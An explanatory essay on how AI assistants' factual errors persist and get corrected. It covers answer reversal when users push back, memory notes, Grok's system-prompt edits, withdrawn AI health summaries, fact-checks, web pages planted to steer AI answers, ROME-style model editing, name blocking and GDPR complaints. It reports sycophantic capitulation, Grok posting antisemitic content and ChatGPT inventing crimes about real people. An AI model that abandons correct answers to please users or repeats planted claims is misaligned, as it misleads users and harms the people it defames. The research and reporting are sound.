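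| Test | Repair rate c | False reversal rate f | Harmful above an accuracy of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
| Small Qwen model, under pressure | 0.125 | 0.418 | 23% |
| Small Llama model, under pressure | 0.140 | 0.431 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, rechecking its own answers | 0.16 | 0.27 | 37% |

For all three real models, the threshold is far below the accuracy people expect of an assistant, so a challenge or recheck that adds no information would usually do more harm than good.

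Larger models may do better, and they differ from one another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models. Each exchange contained a question, an answer the model had already committed to, and one scripted line from a user. They also ran each exchange without the user's line as a control, so that they would not attribute chance changes to the objection.

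Some of the user's lines asserted the opposite answer, and others only questioned the one given. A model's rank on one kind of line barely predicted its rank on the other. So an assistant that resists "No, it's £80" may still give way to "Are you sure?", and testing it with only one kind can't show that it resists both. Models reversed their answers several times as often on questions where they were nearly undecided. But in the worst-affected cases, about half of the total effect came from questions where the model had been certain.

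On questions with a true answer, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Both models could have the same "flip rate", which counts all changes of answer together. They also found that when a model had to reply yes or no, pressure shifted it towards "no". That shift would look like a correction if the right answer was "no", and like giving up a correct answer if it was "yes".

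An assistant may also withdraw its answer without committing to another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) counts these retractions separately, so f leaves out the harm of losing a right answer and c leaves out the benefit of losing a wrong one. The small Llama model retracted between 5% and 15% of its right answers, depending on the kind of pressure.

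The grading also introduces some error. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with a human on 26 of 29 retractions, but it marked 14 other replies as incorrect that the human had read as correct. When this happens after an objection, an assistant that kept its correct answer is recorded as having abandoned it. The judge and the human disagreed most often about replies to simple objections (30.6% of the time), although the differences between kinds of objection could be due to chance.

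A model could use its confidence to decide whether to accept an objection. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that longer answers and answers with more hedging were more likely to change after a counterargument. This fits the earlier finding that feedback corrected almost none of the errors a model repeated consistently. If a model is well calibrated, it is sensible for it to change only the answers it is unsure of, because most of its confident answers are right. This policy fails on confident errors, because the model keeps its wrong answer when users try to correct it.

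A better policy would weigh the reasons in the objection. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), which studies debates between models, measures this by comparing how much more often a model revises its answer under social pressure than alone with how much more often it revises for strong arguments than for weak ones. The score is the first difference divided by the sum of the absolute values of both. It is close to 1 for a model that responds only to pressure and close to 0 for one that responds only to the strength of the argument. A low score doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone can argue well for a false claim.

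### Remedies that keep sound corrections

The easiest way to lower f is to make the assistant less likely to change its answers under any challenge, which tends to lower c as well. Suppose a developer does this to the invented assistant and halves both rates, to c = 0.3 and f = 0.05. If users challenge every answer, accuracy after the challenge rises from 0.87 to 0.885. If they challenge half of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.914. The change would therefore look like an improvement in the climate experiment even though it makes the product worse for discerning users.

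*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses this danger. It separates "unsupported-yielding", in which a model drops a right answer after an objection with no new information, from "rational-updating", in which a model replaces a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. An assistant should do less of the first and as much as possible of the second. However, these definitions leave out the case in which a user offers evidence against a right answer. A model could do well on both measures by accepting any objection that comes with evidence, including a mistaken one like that of the user with last year's letter.

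Asking users for evidence should filter out bare contradictions, which caused most of the reversals in the climate experiment, but it may also lose some sound corrections from users who have no source to hand. The assistant then has to judge the evidence it gets, which is harder. Global Issues reports that in the UNESCO and University College London tests, even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim. Some challenges in those tests also used fabricated evidence, and a model can't detect a fabrication by reading it more carefully if nothing else in its context contradicts it.

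Looking the claim up again avoids some of this. When a user disputes the £84, the product can search for the official page and compare both figures with it. In principle this lowers f and raises c, because the page supports the correct figure whether the user is right or wrong. The earlier finding that revision brought steadier gains with outside sources gives this some support, but it doesn't measure either rate when users object. The method also depends on what the search finds. If it finds an old blog post that confirms the user's mistaken £80, the assistant would adopt that figure and cite the post for it.

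More deliberation is a less promising remedy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on whether statements were true. In one condition the model only had to answer "Are you sure?", in another the user flatly contradicted it, and in a third it listed reasons for and against its judgement before giving a final one. The paper concludes overall that adding such steps makes sycophancy worse. Like any recheck without outside help, listing reasons adds no new facts, and half the reasons are against an answer that may have been right.

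Developers can also train a model on both kinds of objection. They would collect questions it answers correctly and ones it gets wrong, add sound and mistaken objections, and reward the model whenever its final answer is right. A model trained only on mistaken objections could earn full reward by never changing its answer, and one trained only on sound objections could do so by always giving way. Mixing the two removes both shortcuts, provided that the sound and mistaken objections are equally polite, detailed and well sourced. Otherwise the model may learn to judge objections by their style, and a mistaken user can easily write in the same style as a correct one. There is still little evidence that this or any other remedy lowers f without lowering c. A convincing test would report both rates on the same questions before and after the change.

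Even an assistant that keeps the right answer may fail to correct the user. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) looked at how models in several languages respond to questions that contain false information. Some pushed back, but often indirectly or with mixed signals, and the responses were more ambiguous in practical settings and when the prompt carried more authority. The responses neither corrected the misconceptions of crowdworkers who read them nor prevented new ones. A reply such as "You're right that £80 was the rate, and these things do vary" contains no false statement, but the user could easily take it as agreement. "It was £80 until April and is now £84", with a link to the official page, is much harder to misread.

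## Which corrections last without changing the model?

Without a change to the weights, a correction outlasts the conversation only if something puts it back into the context each time the question comes up. A user can save it as a note. A developer or operator can write it into the system prompt, or block the faulty answer instead. A publisher can put it on a page that a search may find. Whenever the correction is missing, the model can repeat the error.

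### Notes that a user saves

Custom instructions are text that a user writes once in the settings, such as "I live in Scotland" or "Give a source for every benefit rate". The product stores the text with the user's account and adds it to the context of each new conversation. Saved memories work similarly, but the assistant writes them, either when the user asks ("Remember that the allowance is £84") or when something in the conversation seems worth keeping. ChatGPT can also search a user's past conversations for relevant material. A correction that exists only in an old conversation is less dependable than a saved one because it comes back only if that search finds it.

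Until recently it was hard to tell which of these notes had affected an answer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT on 5 May, also introduced "memory sources". When ChatGPT personalizes an answer, users can see saved memories or past chats that it used and correct or delete outdated ones. They can also edit saved memories in the settings, or open a temporary chat, which neither uses memory nor adds to it.

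OpenAI warns that the list of sources may leave out some of what shaped an answer, and may show only the most relevant of the past chats that ChatGPT searched. If a user keeps getting £80 and finds no note of that figure on the list, it could still come from an old chat. Asking several times in temporary chats is a better test of whether the memory is at fault.

A saved mistake lasts as long as a saved correction. Suppose the user with last year's letter tells the assistant to remember that the allowance is £80. A month later they ask for help with a yearly budget, without mentioning the rate, and the assistant enters £4,160 instead of £4,368. The user never sees the £80, so they have little reason to object. An example from OpenAI shows how easily this could happen. A user asks only which new tea place to try, and the assistant recommends shops based on a café they often visit and their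 taste for Taiwanese teas. This helps if the old information is right, but an error in it would affect the whole list.

The experiments on objections suggest that a model usually adopts a figure the user supplies, whether or not it is right. But the experiments took place within single conversations, and a short note among many others may have less effect than an objection the user has just typed. A correct note can also go out of date. "The allowance is £84" will be wrong after the next increase, while "Check the allowance on gov.uk before using it" will still be good advice. A user who wants to save the figure itself should include the date and the source.

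### Changes to the system prompt

A developer can correct the answers all users get at once by editing the system prompt, which takes minutes, costs almost nothing and is easy to undo. The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, although most of its problems were political and hateful statements rather than simple factual errors.

In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the system prompt early on 14 May. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide'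 due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the person who made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. xAI therefore promised stricter checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Edits to a system prompt, good or bad, quickly reach all users, so a single employee was able to change what Grok told everybody.

The July changes were deliberate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that, over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the result. That day Grok posted antisemitic and extremist messages, and xAI took it offline.

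According to The Decoder, xAI said that old instructions had slipped back into the prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. In a statement copied on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, xAI attributed the fault to outdated code that ran before the model received its text and was active for 16 hours. If so, the published prompts may not have included everything the model received. It is also unclear how much the instructions added over the holiday weekend contributed.

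The New York Times tested how widely such edits change a model's answers by putting political questions to successive versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's account of the tests, by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Edits prompted by a complaint about some answers had therefore shifted many others, but they didn't override everything the model had learned in training.

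xAI's next model, Grok 4, had new faults. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the company's explanation of two of them. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none to give, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject. Removing the July instructions hadn't removed their results from the web, and the model's own search brought one of them back.

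xAI again edited the prompt, this time telling Grok to rely on "independent analysis" rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It is harder to establish what happened to the permission to be politically incorrect. According to The Decoder, xAI had removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but Grok 4's prompt contained a version of it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* has the line still in place after the new edit, for claims that are well substantiated, while BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* has it removed. Either way, a correction to one model's prompt had not carried over to the next model.

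Narrow instructions should cause fewer side effects. "The weekly allowance has been £84 since April" affects a few questions, whereas "Assume the media are biased" could affect almost any question about current events, and might even lead an assistant to discount a newspaper's correction of its own error. But an operator can't write a line for every fact an assistant might get wrong, and somebody has to update each line when the facts change.

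### Switching off an answer

If a developer can't make an answer reliable, it can stop showing one. Google did this in January 2026 with some of its AI Overviews, the automatic summaries that appear above its search results. The Guardian had found that a search for the normal range for liver blood tests produced numbers that didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Google then withdrew the summaries for that search and for a near-identical one about liver function tests, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*.

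At first, the Guardian could still get AI summaries by rewording the query as "lft reference range" or "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test), and Google said it was reviewing those too. Those summaries were also gone within hours, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*, though Google still offered to answer the same queries in AI Mode, its separate chatbot-style search. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* credits the check that found them gone to the technology site TechCrunch. By then, the top result was sometimes the Guardian's article about the removal.

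Google would not comment on individual removals, but said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and had support from high-quality websites. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, was less concerned about the numbers than about how people would use them. Its policy director, Vanessa Hebditch, told the Guardian that readers could easily miss that the ranges might not apply to their own test, and that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. Both sides could be right, because a correct list of ranges can still mislead if it implies that patients with normal results have nothing to worry about.

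Withdrawing a summary removes its error but doesn't supply the right answer, which the searcher has to work out from the ordinary links. It also leaves summaries on other topics unchanged. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) notes that summaries on cancer and mental health stayed up because, Google said, they linked to well-known and reputable sources. But linking to a good source doesn't guarantee that a summary agrees with it. The Guardian had also found a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, which is often the opposite of medical advice.

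Hebditch called the removals "excellent news", but complained that "nit-picking a single search result" left the larger problem with AI health summaries untouched. In November 2026 her charity, now called Liver UK, joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in an open letter to Britain's minister for AI. Liver UK (2026) says the signatories want safety standards for AI-generated health information, answers based on trusted UK sources, and monitoring of the effects on patients. Basing answers on trusted sources would put the correction into the material an assistant reads, so it could cover many wordings of a question.

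### Publishing a fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether publishing a correction changes AI assistants' answers. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each claim they were checking. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini just before publishing their article, and again afterwards.

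Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Many were about pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight. The total seems to combine the two rounds, because the charity lists 33 errors from before publication and six from after. Several entries cover more than one model, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the figures don't give an error rate.

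The results after publication were mixed:

| Subject | Wrong before the fact-check | After the fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of a Ryanair window | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three correct |
| Green Party campaign video, taken for a victory celebration | Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both correct |
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | Grok correct, both Gemini models still wrong |
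| Video of a 2025 march, dated to 2026 | ChatGPT and all three Gemini models | Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrong |
| Fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok still wrong |
| Remark attributed to Zohran Mamdani, mayor of New York | Grok | Grok dropped the remark but denied that he was mayor |

Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones, and the sixth was Grok's new mistake about Mamdani. If the list is complete, no model made a major error on the other 27 entries in the second round. But Full Fact describes the second-round answers for only five of those 27, so its article doesn't show how often a fact-check works.

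It is also unclear how many of the improvements came from the fact-checks. Other outlets may have debunked the same picture in the meantime, and a model may give a different answer on a second try. The evidence is stronger where the new answer cited Full Fact, as Grok's did about a fake image of burning ambulances. A better test would be to delay some of the fact-checks, chosen at random, for a few days and compare the second answers on those claims with the second answers on the others. However, a charity might reasonably refuse to leave a harmful rumour unanswered for an experiment.

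OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had used the companies' APIs, which let other software send requests to a model, and OpenAI said that this was not the usual ChatGPT experience. It also objected that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. These are fair objections to treating the 39 errors as typical of what the public sees. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, probably when most of the fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini's website would have answered earlier, when the rumours were spreading.

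### Getting the correction into the context

A published correction can fail because the search doesn't fetch it, or because the model reads it and still answers wrongly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on which is more common. The study compared 15 models' ratings of more than 6,000 political claims with PolitiFact's own, using PolitiFact's six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

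Each model's score is its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the six labels. For each label, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall R is the share of claims with that true label that the model labeled correctly. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gets roughly 0.17. Using their weights alone, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

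Models built for step-by-step reasoning gained 0.06 on average, according to Stanford's summary of the work, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Web search helped more, but unevenly. Although the answers were on PolitiFact's website, Google's models rarely cited anything relevant, while OpenAI's often found PolitiFact or another credible source.

DeVerna and colleagues then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the models the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. Raising the number of summaries from three to nine made little difference, because the search usually ranked the right one near the top.

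The summaries also contained PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by finding the right summary and copying the label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models can judge political claims from the evidence. But a publisher issuing a correction wants models to copy it, and the results suggest that most will if they receive the right page. In these tests, the more common failure was that they didn't receive it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better.

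A benefits charity could do the same with a small database of current rates, but somebody would have to maintain it. Stanford points out that a large system of this kind would have to cover many topics, stay up to date and deal with conflicting evidence. It also couldn't help with a new rumour until someone had checked it.

### False pages come in the same way

Open web search can bring in disinformation as well as corrections, because no one approves the sources first. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, using the assistants' ordinary websites with search turned on. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations, Perplexity in 80% and Qwen Chat in 63%. But the assistants also cited a disinformation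 site in 3.5% (Perplexity) to 15% (GPT-5) of conversations. For claims about the war in Ukraine, about three-quarters of the disinformation citations were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda.

Part of the difference arises because GPT-5 cited 20 sources per conversation on average and Perplexity only six, so GPT-5 had more chances to include a bad one. An assistant may also cite a false page in order to reject it, so a citation doesn't always mean the assistant repeated the false claim. Poor sources made up 2.2% of GPT-5's rated citations without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, and 0.4% with it.

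A single web page can be enough to plant a false claim in AI assistants' answers. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. The article described a South Dakota contest that never happened. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

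The trick probably worked because nobody else had written about the subject. If the web contains only one page on a question, a search will return that page, and nothing else in the context will contradict it. The same made-up claim about a well-documented sport would have appeared among thousands of other pages. Few other pages cover a new rumour when a fact-check of it is published, which may be why some of Full Fact's articles changed answers within days.

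The false claim did not last long once it was publicized. When Gizmodo asked, Google's summary stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating, and ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the claim to a misleading or humorous source. But a Business Insider reporter tried to replace Germain with a hot-dog title of her own and failed. Germain suspects that his version had more influence because other pages mentioned it, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim to debunk it. He had also invented some champion hula-hooping traffic police. When the interviewer from Scientific American searched for them, Google described two as real.

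Other planted claims have more serious consequences. Gizmodo mentions an AI answer that described a cannabis brand's products as "free from side effects", and recommendations of hair-transplant clinics and gold investments that came straight from press releases. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports similar tactics for medical supplements and retirement savings.

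On 15 May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as spam. A site that does this may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google calls the change a clarification, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, confirms that it added no new rules. Google began a round of enforcement in June.

Enforcement is hard because planted text can look like honest advice. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* describes an unreviewed preprint from Cornell Tech in which short comments added to community pages were enough to steer some AI research tools. None of the defences the researchers tried stopped this without making the tools' reports worse. Testers also planted new made-up claims after Google changed its policy, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*.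 A filter strict enough to exclude unknown websites would also exclude honest ones, such as a small charity that was the first to post the new £84 rate.

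## Can one false claim be removed from a model?

Researchers have also tried model editing, in which they change a small part of the weights to alter one fact without retraining the whole model.

### Where a model keeps a fact

A model computes its answers from its weights rather than looking them up in a list of facts. To complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of", it converts each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the vectors by its weights and adds the result to the vectors it received. Many weights help make "Seattle" the most likely next word, and the same weights contribute to answers about other buildings, cities and people.

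Some places in the model still matter more than others for recalling a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for these places in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model normally, then added random noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the answer. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal vector at a time to its normal value to see which ones brought the answer back. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the end of the subject's name in layer 15, one of the middle layers, recovered 8.7 of those points, just under half.

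### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts at that spot. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats part of one middle layer as a memory. The weights in this part form a matrix W. Multiplying W by a key k, a vector that represents the subject, produces a value Wk, a vector that represents the information stored about that subject.

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the key, k*, by running the name "Space Needle" through the model after about 50 short random texts and averaging the vectors that reach the memory. It then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search also penalizes values that change how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model goes on treating it as the same sort of thing. Finally, ROME changes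 the weights so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the memory's other contents as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Λ is the gap between the value the researcher wants and the value the memory gives now, scaled so that the edit closes the gap exactly. C, the key covariance, describes which directions the memory's keys usually point in. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

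A made-up memory with two dimensions illustrates the formula. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, k* produces (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The scaling factor is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding that matrix to W gives Ŵ, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key k* now produces (0, 1), which is v*.

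But the edit also affects other keys. The key (0.6, 0.8), which might represent a related subject, produced (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and now produces (0, 1.4). This unintended change happens because the key points partly in the same direction as k*. Their overlap is 0.6, so the key receives 0.6 of the correction. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k* and keeps its old value.

C can reduce this spillover for keys that the model uses often. Suppose the memory's existing keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and nine copies of (0.6, 0.8). The same edit then moves (0.6, 0.8) only slightly, to about (0.51, 0.89), but it moves (0, 1), which it previously left unchanged, to about (0.64, 0.36). The formula reduces changes to common keys by allowing larger changes to rare ones, and in a real model the rare ones may well belong to obscure people and local facts.

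ROME did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time, and checked how often the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, it did so in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with rewordings. When they asked about similar subjects, for which the answers should not have changed, the model still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary retraining of a single layer on each new statement also reached 100% on the original wording, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

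The researchers intended ROME for studying how models recall facts, not for correcting models in practice. It changes one fact at a time and in one direction only. If an edit changes the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?", changing the answer to "What is Seattle's best-known landmark?" takes a second edit. A successful edit can also lead to new errors. When the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister.

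### Facts that should change together

Correcting one fact often means that others must change too. If the weekly allowance goes up, so does the yearly total, and someone who receives it may no longer qualify for a benefit with an income limit. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built a test for them, RippleEdits. The leading editing methods of the time often failed to update the related facts. An assistant could therefore give the new weekly rate but still state the old yearly total.

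*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes in other facts mainly to correlations between the model's internal vectors. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the edit spread to a key because of the key's direction, regardless of the subject it represented. An edit can therefore change logically unrelated facts and fail to update those that follow from it. Ripple effects remained a research problem in 2026.

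### Testing edits as users would

Later studies of editing reported success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that those studies' tests were too easy. They collected 19,249 questions and answers from three ordinary question-answering tests, found the ones that a model got wrong, and used six editing methods to insert the right answers, starting each edit from the original model. When they then questioned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, in a normal way, it answered correctly only 38.5% of the time on average.

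The older tests made success easier in several ways. They often used the exact wording of the edit as the test question. They also used "teacher forcing", in which the tester supplies each correct word before the model predicts the next, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. They stopped the model once its answer was as long as the correct one, and gave credit for partly correct answers. In one example, an edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An older test would have stopped the answer at "April 1st" and marked it correct. For ROME on the newer Llama 3 8B, letting the model finish its answers cut the success rate from 95.4% to 47.8% when the question came without instructions.

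Individual methods' scores ranged from 1.2% to 61.1%, around the average of 38.5%. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, including a harder test in which Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another to the same model. FT-M is a restricted form of retraining, and MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at once. GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add memory to the model.

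| Method | One edit, older test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

So a single ROME edit worked about two times in three, and Yang and colleagues found only minor side effects from single edits. A developer with one urgent error might accept that success rate, since it could test the result and try again. But new errors keep appearing in a deployed assistant, and after 1,000 edits the methods had either lost nearly all of the corrections or damaged nearly everything else. GRACE kept every unrelated answer, but only because it had hardly changed the model's answers.

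To see how the damage built up, the researchers used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but the model lost more of it with each later batch. The later batches also worked less well from the start.

### The methods of 2026

Newer methods last longer, though they haven't solved the problem. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that with existing methods, Llama 3 8B began to lose both general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000 of 20,000 successive edits. HiEdit tries to limit this by choosing which layers to change for each fact. The 5,000 figure isn't directly comparable with the collapse at 1,000, because it comes from ZsRE, an older set of questions on which Yang and colleagues found that the usual scoring inflated results. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) found a decline much earlier when it tested how well models followed instructions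 after a series of edits. Its own method's score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

It may be better to insert all the corrections in one calculation than one after another. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that batch editing was still effective with 10,000 facts, while the leading one-at-a-time methods performed much worse. A developer could keep the original weights and a list of corrections, and redo the batch whenever the list grew. However, Yang and colleagues also tried batches in their realistic test, and no method scored above 30% with 1,000 facts. The two experiments used different questions, so it is unclear how well the newer result would apply to real users.

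Another difficulty is that edits often work only for the wording the editor used. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report progress on this by also training the model to prefer answers that use the new fact. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system looks up the correction, adds it to the user's question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer while it writes the reply. The paper reports that LightEdit outperformed existing methods for long series of edits on three sets of questions. Much of this method is retrieval, which an operator can already use without access to the weights.

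No developer appears to have said publicly that it uses model editing to correct a deployed assistant. In 2025, Yang and colleagues described its effectiveness in real applications as "unexplored", and most of the experiments used small models that anyone can download. A company might edit a model without announcing it. But when people have asked OpenAI to correct false statements about them, it has offered to block information rather than edit the model.

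### Blocking a name

A developer can leave a false claim in the model but stop it from reaching the user. A filter checks the reply as the model produces it and cuts the reply off if a listed name or phrase appears. When Google withdrew some health summaries, it did so based on the search query rather than the answer.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it tried to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found that other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it unblocked the name. At least two of the others had known grievances. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened legal action in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been to prison for bribery, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI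 Overview Misinformation*. ChatGPT had also falsely accused Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. Complaints like theirs probably explain why ChatGPT couldn't write their names, although OpenAI didn't confirm this.

A filter that blocks a person's name is quick to set up and reliable for the exact name, but it can't tell a false statement from a true one. The filter on Brian Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from naming him in the false bribery story, but also from naming him in a correction. Other people called Brian Hood couldn't get a letter or CV with their name on it. The false claim could also still appear in an answer that identified him only by job and town.

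### The right to correct personal data

People can also turn to the law when an assistant makes false claims about them. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. A model's developer cannot comply the way a bank can, by changing an entry in its customer records, because a model has no such entry.

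The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb tested this with a complaint against OpenAI on 29 April 2024. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI told him it could not stop ChatGPT from generating the wrong date. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Hit By Austrian Complaint Over ChatGPT ‘False Data’* adds that OpenAI could filter or block requests about him, but this would block all information about him. noyb filed the complaint in Austria, and it passed to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its main European establishment there. noyb's case record, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in late 2025.

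noyb's second complaint, from 20 March 2025, concerns a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no such history, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* notes that the answer also included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output, retrain its model to eliminate such results and pay a fine. This case has also gone to Ireland, and noyb listed it as pending in November 2026.

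ChatGPT has since gained web search and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, according to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*. noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system. That may be at most partly true, because the model may never have contained a claim that Holmen killed anyone. It may have had little information about him and generated a plausible story to go with a Norwegian name. If so, there is no false fact to delete. Model editing also suits his case poorly, since methods such as ROME replace one answer with another. That could correct Schrems's date of birth, but Holmen needs the model to respond that it has no information about him.

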